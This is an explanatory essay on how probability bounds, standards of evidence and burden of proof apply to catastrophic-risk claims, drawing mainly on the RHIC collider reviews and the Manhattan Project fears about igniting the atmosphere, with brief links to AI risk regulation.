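# Standards of certainty and published probability bounds for claims that AI research could cause catastrophe

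## What a probability bound says and who has to prove it

A catastrophic-risk claim is a claim that a research programme or a technology could cause mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists examined a catastrophic-risk claim around 2000, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began to collide gold nuclei. Similar claims now concern laboratory work on dangerous viruses and the development of advanced AI. Each time, somebody had to decide whether the work should go ahead, and the decision depended on what would count as good enough evidence that the research would not kill everyone.

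Some scientists have answered with a probability. To interpret a figure such as "less than one in fifty million", a reader needs to know whether it is an upper bound or a best estimate, and what period it covers.

### Upper bounds and point estimates

An upper bound is a statement that a probability is no higher than a given figure, while a point estimate is a single best guess at the probability. In conversation, "below 1%" is easy to confuse with "about 1%", but a risk below 1% may well be zero.

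In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) used this distinction to criticize the safety reviews of RHIC. In one review, Dar and colleagues had put an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million, on the chance that ten years of collisions would quickly destroy the Earth. They derived the bound from the observed rate of exploding stars, since a higher risk should have produced effects that astronomers have not seen. An argument of this form limits how large the risk can be but does not show where the true value lies below that limit. Kent adds that the true risk is exactly zero if current physical theory is right.

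Kent advises anyone who has only a bound to assume the worst case, which is that the risk equals the bound. If they would not go ahead at that level of risk, the bound alone is insufficient, although it may still form part of a wider case with other arguments. This rule is strict, but it is hard to fault when the bound is the only evidence, because nothing in the bound supports a lower figure.

### The confidence behind a probability

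A probability is separate from the confidence one places in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* illustrates this with two coins. One landed heads in about half of a hundred observed tosses, while nobody has any data on the other, which could have any bias. The sensible probability of heads is 50% for both, but only the tested coin has evidence behind that figure. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence the "weight" of an argument, and observed that it grows with new evidence, whichever way that evidence points.

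Philosophers disagree about how to represent weight. Some would give the tested coin the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin the whole range from 0 to 1. Others would give both coins exactly 0.5 and reply that the difference lies in how much new evidence changes each number. One more toss hardly changes the probability for the tested coin but changes it a good deal for the unknown coin. That reply suggests checking any published risk figure by asking how far a single new finding would shift it. The reasoning also needs checking, because, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out, a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

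A probability can be read as a frequency or as a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of trials in which an event occurs, so it requires a series of trials. A degree of belief is how strongly a reasonable person should expect the event on the available evidence, so it can apply to something that happens once or never.

The frequency reading fits human extinction badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the "problem of the single case", in which a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Writers on extinction therefore tend to use degrees of belief. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002)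 treats the first atomic test the same way. Igniting the atmosphere was physically impossible, but the people involved faced a risk as long as they did not know that. A risk in this sense can therefore fall because somebody finishes a calculation, even if the bomb stays the same.

### Per year, per experiment, per programme

Every probability of catastrophe needs a time period. Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10% over ten years. If the risk is the same each year, the yearly probability p satisfies (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives p ≈ 1.05%. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close because the probabilities are small. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a century.

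By the same arithmetic, if each experiment independently carries a risk p of catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe in n experiments is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A laboratory planning one experiment may find a risk of one in a thousand tolerable, but the combined risk is 39% if its field runs 500 such experiments.

Dar and colleagues wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent objected that the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. A run of 500 million years is fifty million ten-year runs, and with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ in each, the total risk is again about 63%. The bound of one in fifty million applied only to the planned ten years. It must also be converted before it is compared with official limits such as the British radiation limits that Kent cites, which are yearly figures.

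### Expected deaths

The size of a loss matters as well as its probability. A common way to combine them is expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million both come to 10 expected deaths.

With a world population of six billion, the collider bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths. Another review team, Busza and colleagues, gave bounds from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on how cautious their assumptions were. The most cautious assumptions give the 10⁻⁵ bound, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculates that the bound would have to be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to guarantee less than one expected death.

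Alvaro de Rújula, who led a safety panel at the European physics laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The objection has some appeal. Most people ignore risks of 2 × 10⁻⁸ to their own lives, which is roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. And although the multiplication gives 120 deaths, the collider would kill either everyone or no one.

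Kent's answer relies on two standard assumptions of risk analysis, that people are right to dislike gambles and that the loss of many lives is at least as bad as the sum of the same number of individual losses. If both hold, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as the certain death of 120. Kent thinks the authorities would clearly never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. Anyone who finds the multiplication absurd needs to say which assumption fails, and calling the probability small doesn't do that. Kent partly concedes another objection, that the calculation counts harms and leaves out benefits, because large benefits could justify a risk even though they couldn't make it negligible.

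The acceptable bound also depends on how much weight future lives get. Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the present population. Bostrom uses a figure of 10¹⁶, which assumes one billion people living on Earth at any time for a billion years, and concludes that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Many people give future lives much less weight, or none. Counting future lives can tighten the acceptable bound by a factor of ten million, which is more than the gap between the most and least cautious bounds of Busza and colleagues.

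Work on AI risk management uses the same two factors. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) draw on an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further and proposes that limits on AI misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, be based on expected harm.

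### What a clean record can support

Where an activity has a history, the simplest bound comes from counting. Suppose that it has run n times without a failure, that each run had the same unknown chance p of failing, and that the runs were independent. The probability of such a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising the record. By convention, statisticians exclude values of p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. At the borderline,

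(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3% at that confidence level.

This rule is routine in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for more than 30 patients. The paper was addressed to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Drug regulators require the rule when a side effect did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

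The table shows the exact bound next to a point estimate from the same record. The estimate uses Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that the chance of failure on the next trial after n successes is 1/(n + 2).

| Clean trials | Upper bound (95% confidence) | Laplace's point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |

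A single success excludes only failure rates above 95%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and representative. A thousand tests that share one hidden flaw may provide little more evidence than one test, and tests of a weak system give no bound for a stronger system that behaves differently. Bostrom similarly points out that our species has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, which is good evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but has no such history with technologies that do not exist yet.

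The statisticians Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, criticise the 3/n rule for a different reason: it ignores everything else people know. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% and the observed frequency is zero, but neither figure is much use to a doctor choosing between the new agent and an old one with a known risk of 0.15%. They therefore started with a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs before seeing the data, and centred it on the old agent's risk. After the 167 clean cases, the estimated risk to the next patient was 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true rate was below 0.11%.

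The drawback of this method is that the answer depends on the prior. Even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral, ten clean cases gave 95% limits ranging from almost zero to 24%. A technology that nobody has built usually has no trials, so the answer comes entirely from the prior.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can lead to a risky decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when calculated with the 3/n bound on the false-positive rate, and 5.3% with their best estimate of that rate. The bound made the illness look less likely because it assumed more false positives. They recommend reporting the full range of uncertainty instead of a single worst case.

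### Who has to make the case

The burden of proof falls either on those who say an activity is safe or on those who say it is dangerous. Where it falls hardly matters when the evidence is strong, but it can decide the outcome when the evidence is thin. If a system has passed ten independent tests, a regulator who allows anything that critics have not shown to be dangerous will approve it. A regulator who requires the developer to show a failure rate below 1% will refuse, because ten passes only support an upper bound of 26%.

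The essay *Shifting the burden of proof* objects that some AI evaluators presume a model safe unless they find evidence of danger. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would instead require developers of high-risk AI to present evidence that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets, and it includes nuclear safety among its precedents. The dispute extends to compensation after an accident. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, argues for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not anyone proves carelessness. Its reason is that victims cannot see the design and safety choices made inside an AI company. Such a rule may help after a serious accident, but not after a catastrophe that leaves no one able to sue.

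If nobody knows what a proof of safety for an advanced AI system would contain, literally requiring developers to provide one amounts to a ban. Delaying a new technology can also prolong existing hazards that it would reduce. Bostrom warned in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle that assign the burden of proof can easily become "unreasonably simplistic". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) accepts that full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) are not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of its day, and concludes that pauses in development are likely to be necessary. Much of the disagreement is thus over whether halting development is a flaw in the rule or what the rule is meant to do. Asking for evidence that risk is below a stated level, as *Affirmative safety* does, is less demanding than asking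 for certainty, but someone still has to choose the level and find a way to measure risk against it.

Kent wanted that choice made before any particular experiment came up for approval, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. In the collider case, the standard came from physicists whom the laboratories chose to consult.

The case for placing the burden of proof on developers is strongest where society could not recover from the first failure. Societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters largely by suffering them, finding the causes and changing what they did. Human extinction would leave, in Bostrom's words, "no opportunity to learn from errors", so precautions have to come before the evidence that would normally justify them. Milder versions of a disaster can sometimes provide some of that evidence, as small meteor impacts help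 scientists estimate the frequency of large ones. But Bostrom found no precedent of any size for most of the serious risks he listed.

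## Calculation from theory and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer met a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb. The bomb would release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. But according to the official *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), much of the discussion was about another weapon. Edward Teller had proposed using the heat of a fission bomb to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusing light nuclei also releases energy.

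Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse. If the energy they released made more nitrogen fuse nearby, the reaction could spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. Oppenheimer took a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report Compton's later recollection that the two men concluded they needed further experiments. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who would soon lead the theoretical work at Los Alamos, checked the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He described the episode in a 1991 interview, published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

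### Energy gained and energy lost

The most detailed early calculation available is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602 after its Los Alamos number. Burning would spread through the air only if the burning region produced heat faster than it lost it, so LA-602 compares the two rates at each temperature.

The energy that fusion produces each second, per nitrogen nucleus, is

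gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre, and v is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section, σ, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The brackets mean an average over the speeds found at that temperature, and the ½ avoids counting each collision twice. MeV stands for a million electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature. 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

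Hot nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, which give it off as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The safety factor is this loss divided by the gain. When it is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out. Air would have an ignition temperature only if the safety factor fell to 1 at some temperature.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the authors adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers". They assumed that every fusion was the most energetic kind, which produces magnesium and helium and releases 17.7 MeV, and that this energy stayed where it was released. In one version of the calculation, they also assumed that two nuclei fused whenever they touched, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because both are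 positively charged. Below a collision energy of about 8.6 MeV, they can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, which quickly becomes rarer as the energy falls. A second version included this effect.

Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature, even without the repulsion. But the safety factor fell as the air became hotter, and just above 10 MeV it was only 1.6. The paper called this the one disquieting feature of the result.

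A temperature of 10 MeV is well over 100 billion degrees. The air around an existing bomb reached about one million degrees, according to Bethe's (1946) public explanation of the problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The hot region would also have to be large enough for the fusion products to deposit their energy inside it, which LA-602 puts at a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of uranium, which would release more than a million times the energy of the first atomic bomb. In a larger fireball, X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. LA-602 predicts that this extra loss would stop any reaction within a few hundred metres.

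They wrote in their summary that the extra loss makes a chain reaction in air "impossible", but on the last page they concluded only that it would be "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread. They left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They also warned that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

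### What the physicists knew before the test

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. We therefore cannot tell from the report exactly what calculations the physicists had when they went ahead.

The wartime case for safety rested on a calculation of the same kind. Hawkins describes it as coming from the early period of the project and also using the most energetic reaction and the largest cross sections that theory allowed. At an assumed temperature of 3 MeV, losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60. That temperature was 100 times higher than the one the physicists expected at the start of a deuterium reaction, and a fission bomb would be cooler still. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report in 1943, which remains unpublished.

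It also rested almost entirely on theory. Wiescher and Langanke note that no experimental data existed on the relevant cross sections, so the physicists could not yet rule out ignition by measurement. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then needed "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was arguing that a fusion bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to emphasize the earlier uncertainty, but the lack of data was real.

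Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from checking the work, and that the scientists were vulnerable to motivated thinking because they wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that a second team could have analysed the problem separately and that a "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead. The reasoning did not reach everyone inside the project either. Bethe said in 1991 that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Bethe was confident enough in the result that his only worry at the test was whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped to design, would work.

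In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the missing measurements of how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. The laboratory did not tell the young scientists who used the accelerator why the data were wanted. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

A much stronger calculation followed in 1975, after an alarming article in the *Bulletin* led US officials to ask the Livermore weapons laboratory for a fresh assessment. Its director replied in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, using a nitrogen cross section five times the geometric size at high energies. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. For the sea, they assumed a 500-megaton explosion in water with more than 100 times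 the real amount of deuterium, and fusion added 0.006%. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". Four years later Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also of Livermore, calculated that igniting an ocean would require about twenty times as much deuterium as the real ocean contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### The figure of three in a million

None of these calculations produced a probability. The famous probability first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck says Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that calculation had "proved the figures slightly less".

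Three in a million was thus the highest probability Compton would accept, and the calculation supposedly gave some unstated lower number. Later writers lost this distinction between the limit and the result. H. C. Dudley, the radiation physicist whose article led to the Livermore study, cited three in a million as the estimated probability. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth of Buck's.

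Bethe rejected the number altogether. He wrote in reply to Dudley, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and added that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Buck's interview with Compton is also in some doubt. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

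It is very unlikely that anyone calculated such a probability. Hawkins and LA-602 give only ratios of energy lost to energy gained. Turning a ratio of 60 into a probability would have required an estimate of the chance that the physicists had understated the gain sixtyfold, or had missed another process that made up the difference, and neither document contains one. Perhaps Compton did name a level of risk he would tolerate, and the matching result came from a faulty memory or from Buck's misunderstanding.

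A limit of three in a million would have been lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so by the arithmetic Kent applied to the collider bounds, it would have allowed nearly 7,000 expected deaths. The episode nevertheless inspired the name of the "Compton constant", a proposed estimate of the probability that humans will lose control of an advanced AI.

Bethe's objection does not apply if probability means a degree of belief, and his wording became firmer over the years. He told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and by 1976 he was calling it impossible. The physics had not changed, but there was much more evidence about it by then.

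### Castle Bravo and the reaction left out

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a fusion bomb at Bikini Atoll with a yield of 15 megatons. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, while a picture caption in the *Bulletin*'s reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb gives 6.

The error concerned the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion, and had removed much of the lithium-7 before the test. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 that remained and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Ord writes that the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The explosion spread radiation over a much larger area than planned and caused an international incident.

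Ord uses this mistake to question the earlier ignition calculation, since Los Alamos scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion by then. He thinks the world should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the ignition calculation, and he is not convinced that the wartime scientists met that standard. One failure is not enough to estimate how often such calculations fail, but it shows that expertise and effort do not guarantee a correct result.

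However, the Bravo designers wanted an accurate yield, so they had no reason to exaggerate the contribution of a material they thought inert. The ignition calculation was an attempt to find the worst case. A threefold mistake in the energy released would have reduced a safety factor of 60 to about 20 and eliminated one of 1.6, though the 1.6 figure applied only at an unreachable temperature and with a cross section already set far too high.

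Pessimistic assumptions about known reactions cannot protect against a reaction that nobody has considered, and such a reaction is why the Bravo prediction failed. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged this limit when they left open the possibility that the air could burn in a less simple way. In 1974 the scientist J. R. McNally suggested one, in which the products of one fusion reaction would trigger the next. Batzel's staff could test this mechanism only because McNally had described it. They found that it failed, partly because side reactions absorbed the particles needed to continue the chain.

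A calculation like this can show that a catastrophe is impossible if it includes every physical process that matters. If energy losses then exceed gains at every temperature, the air cannot burn and the risk is zero. But the calculation cannot show that its list of processes is complete. Hawkins was careful to rule out only the one method "now known" by which a bomb could destroy the Earth.

There were good reasons to trust the list for nitrogen. Bethe argued in 1946 that the particles around a bomb have less energy than those physicists routinely study, and that experiments had always confirmed the theory of tunnelling for light nuclei at low energies. Even with the strongest possible resonance, a sharp rise in the reaction rate at a particular energy, the reaction would be far too slow to ignite the atmosphere. He was less confident about extrapolating to higher energies, "where new phenomena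 will certainly come in", and he insisted on a new analysis before any test of an improved bomb.

Bethe also drew on evidence from the stars, which contain the same common elements as air and water and have kept them for billions of years at temperatures he put at about twenty times those around a bomb. If those elements could react quickly under such conditions, they would have done so in the stars, even through a reaction no physicist had thought of. He counted this only as supplementary evidence because the temperatures inside stars were themselves calculated from theory.

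## Bounds from natural evidence in the particle collider reviews

Bethe used the stars only to support a calculation. The 1999 dispute over RHIC was partly about how much such natural evidence could establish by itself. In July of that year, *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. Wilczek thought a disaster "not plausible", but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of exotic matter. He compared them to ice-9, a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches, according to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999). Media inquiries then surged, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

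John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to compile the safety arguments about each disaster scenario in one report. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason to delay the collider. Their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, contains the bounds from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ that Kent later converted into expected deaths.

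### The three scenarios

The panel dismissed black holes with a short calculation. A mass M squeezed into a radius R becomes a black hole when the ratio 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. They took the largest mass and the smallest radius that a RHIC collision could involve and arrived at 10⁻²². (Their inputs actually give about 10⁻³³, so the slip overstated the danger.)

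The vacuum scenario supposes that empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then tip a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. The panel doubted that theory alone could give a compelling limit, so it turned to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had worked out in 1983 how often cosmic rays collide with each other. About 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC energies have happened near enough and long enough ago for any resulting destruction to have reached us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger the change. For nuclei as heavy as gold, which are much rarer in cosmic rays,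 the bound is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Strangelets took up most of the report because the danger, if it existed, was specific to collisions between heavy nuclei. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. For a disaster, all of the following would have to be true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star. Searches had found no sign of stable strange matter anywhere.
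- Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second. Surface effects should make small lumps unstable.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- The most stable form of the lump has a negative charge. Theory favours a positive charge.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would gather electrons and behave like an ordinary atom, while a negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and absorb another nucleus. The panel knew of no absolute barrier to this growth. Dar and colleagues describe the end result as a ball about 100 metres in radius with roughly the mass of the Earth.

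Jaffe and his co-authors considered the production of a strangelet one of the least plausible steps in the disaster scenario. The collisions are far too hot for something so loosely bound, and physicists compared the task to making an ice cube in a furnace. Earlier experiments had also shown that when nuclei collide, each additional proton or neutron makes a cluster of particles about 50 times rarer. The panel assumed that each strange quark makes it another five times rarer. If that pattern holds, a negative strangelet about as heavy as 20 protons would appear once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, which gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime. The estimate depends on the pattern continuing far beyond what experimenters had checked, since direct searches had excluded strangelets only down to about one in 10⁹ collisions.

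### From the Moon to a probability

The cosmic-ray argument about strangelets begins with the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Both cosmic rays and lunar soil contain iron. The panel calculated that iron nuclei with at least the energy of Brookhaven's older accelerator strike iron nuclei in the soil about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second. Over five billion years, that comes to about 10²⁸ collisions.

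Let p be the probability that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet. The expected number made on the Moon is then 10²⁸ × p. One would have converted the whole Moon into strange matter, which has not happened, so the expected number cannot be much above 1, and p is at most about 10⁻²⁸. If p is the same at RHIC, the total risk from its 2 × 10¹¹ collisions is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

That figure is too favourable, because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and would probably break up against other nuclei before it stopped. RHIC collides two beams of equal energy head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and its products keep moving. The panel modelled the breakup and cut the number of useful collisions by a factor of a million, which raised the bound to 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

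They then repeated the calculation with stricter ideas about which natural collisions count as similar to those in RHIC.

| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon | Number after allowing for break-up | Upper bound on RHIC's ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
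| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

The bound weakens from one in fifty billion to no bound as the natural collisions become more like the experiment, because very heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and high-energy nuclei of any kind are rarer than low-energy ones. The panel had reasons to prefer the most favourable row. They believed that iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold, and that lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets. The bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ therefore depends on some theory about strangelets as well as on the survival of the Moon.

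In 2015, Kent noted that the panel's bounds correspond to an expected number of one strangelet on the Moon, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. At the 95% confidence used in the 3/n rule, each bound would be about three times higher.

### Collisions between cosmic rays

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who worked at CERN, wanted a bound that did not depend on theories of how strangelets form. They assumed the worst case for the lunar argument, in which collisions produce only slow strangelets and all those made on the Moon break up. They therefore needed natural collisions like those between two opposing beams, and found them in open space, where two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet head-on.

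A strangelet from such a collision would survive and come to rest in the thin gas between the stars. Strangelets would accumulate there over ten billion years, and some would end up in new stars as the gas collapsed. If p is again the probability per collision, a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average. One would be enough to consume the star and release about a hundred times the energy of a supernova.

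A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets increased that rate by half, or 0.0025 explosions a year. So

(2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars × 10¹⁶ × p) / 10¹⁰ years < 0.0025 per year

which gives p < 10⁻¹⁹. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in fifty million.

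The bound depends on several assumptions. Nobody had measured how many nuclei as heavy as lead reach RHIC energies in cosmic rays, so the authors extrapolated from lower energies. They also assumed that the destruction of a star would be visible. If it were very slow, the bound would be a hundred times weaker. Finally, they assumed that the process would not stop early, since astronomers could easily miss a lump of strange matter with the mass of the Earth inside a star. The authors thought that stopping early would require the laws governing strangelets to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

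A more serious gap appears if strangelets decay within a few seconds. One made at RHIC would have time to stop in the surrounding material and start growing, while one made in space would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the supernova bound fails in this case. The lunar bound does not, because a strangelet on the Moon would start absorbing matter as quickly as one on Earth.

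The two bounds have different weaknesses, and they fail together only if strangelets emerge almost at rest and also decay within a certain range of times. The panel found this combination highly contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) listed further ways the bounds could fail, but added that none of them weakened the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

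### Kent's limit and the physicists' answer

The first version of the Brookhaven report was more confident about the natural evidence. It gave lunar bounds as weak as one in 10,000 and described them as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent suspected that this assessment confused ruling out near-certain disaster with ruling out a small chance of it. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. Its survival therefore excludes near-certain disaster, but not a one-in-10,000 chance, which would imply only about one such strangelet.

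Kent calculated that even the supernova bound allowed 120 expected deaths, so the risk had not been proved negligible. To find an acceptable level, he looked at British policy on radioactive waste. Regulators wanted the yearly risk of serious harm from certain accidents to stay below one in a million, and such accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. If a typical accident kills five people, the policy allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For a world population of six billion, a yearly extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ gives the same number of expected deaths. Kent argued that an acceptable risk should be well below this, and below 10⁻²² a year if future lives count as much as present ones.

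The supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times Kent's less demanding limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Even the most favourable lunar bound is about 2,000 times that limit. Jaffe and colleagues thought that Dar's team had been too cautious. They calculated that the supernova bound tightens to about 10⁻²¹ over RHIC's lifetime, or 10⁻²² a year, if iron nuclei at lower energies can stand in for gold at RHIC energies. That easily meets Kent's limit, but the bound relies on the panel's theory of how strangelets form, and it still fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star.

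In response to Kent's criticisms, the panel revised its report to withdraw the reassuring descriptions of the bounds and said that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It also wrote that the cosmic-ray analyses were not "central to the argument for safety at RHIC", which in its view rested on basic physics. The panel fairly pointed out that inventing assumptions to escape a bound does not make a disaster more likely. But Kent objected that the public had heard a different argument. As he understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the strength of the original report, and Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

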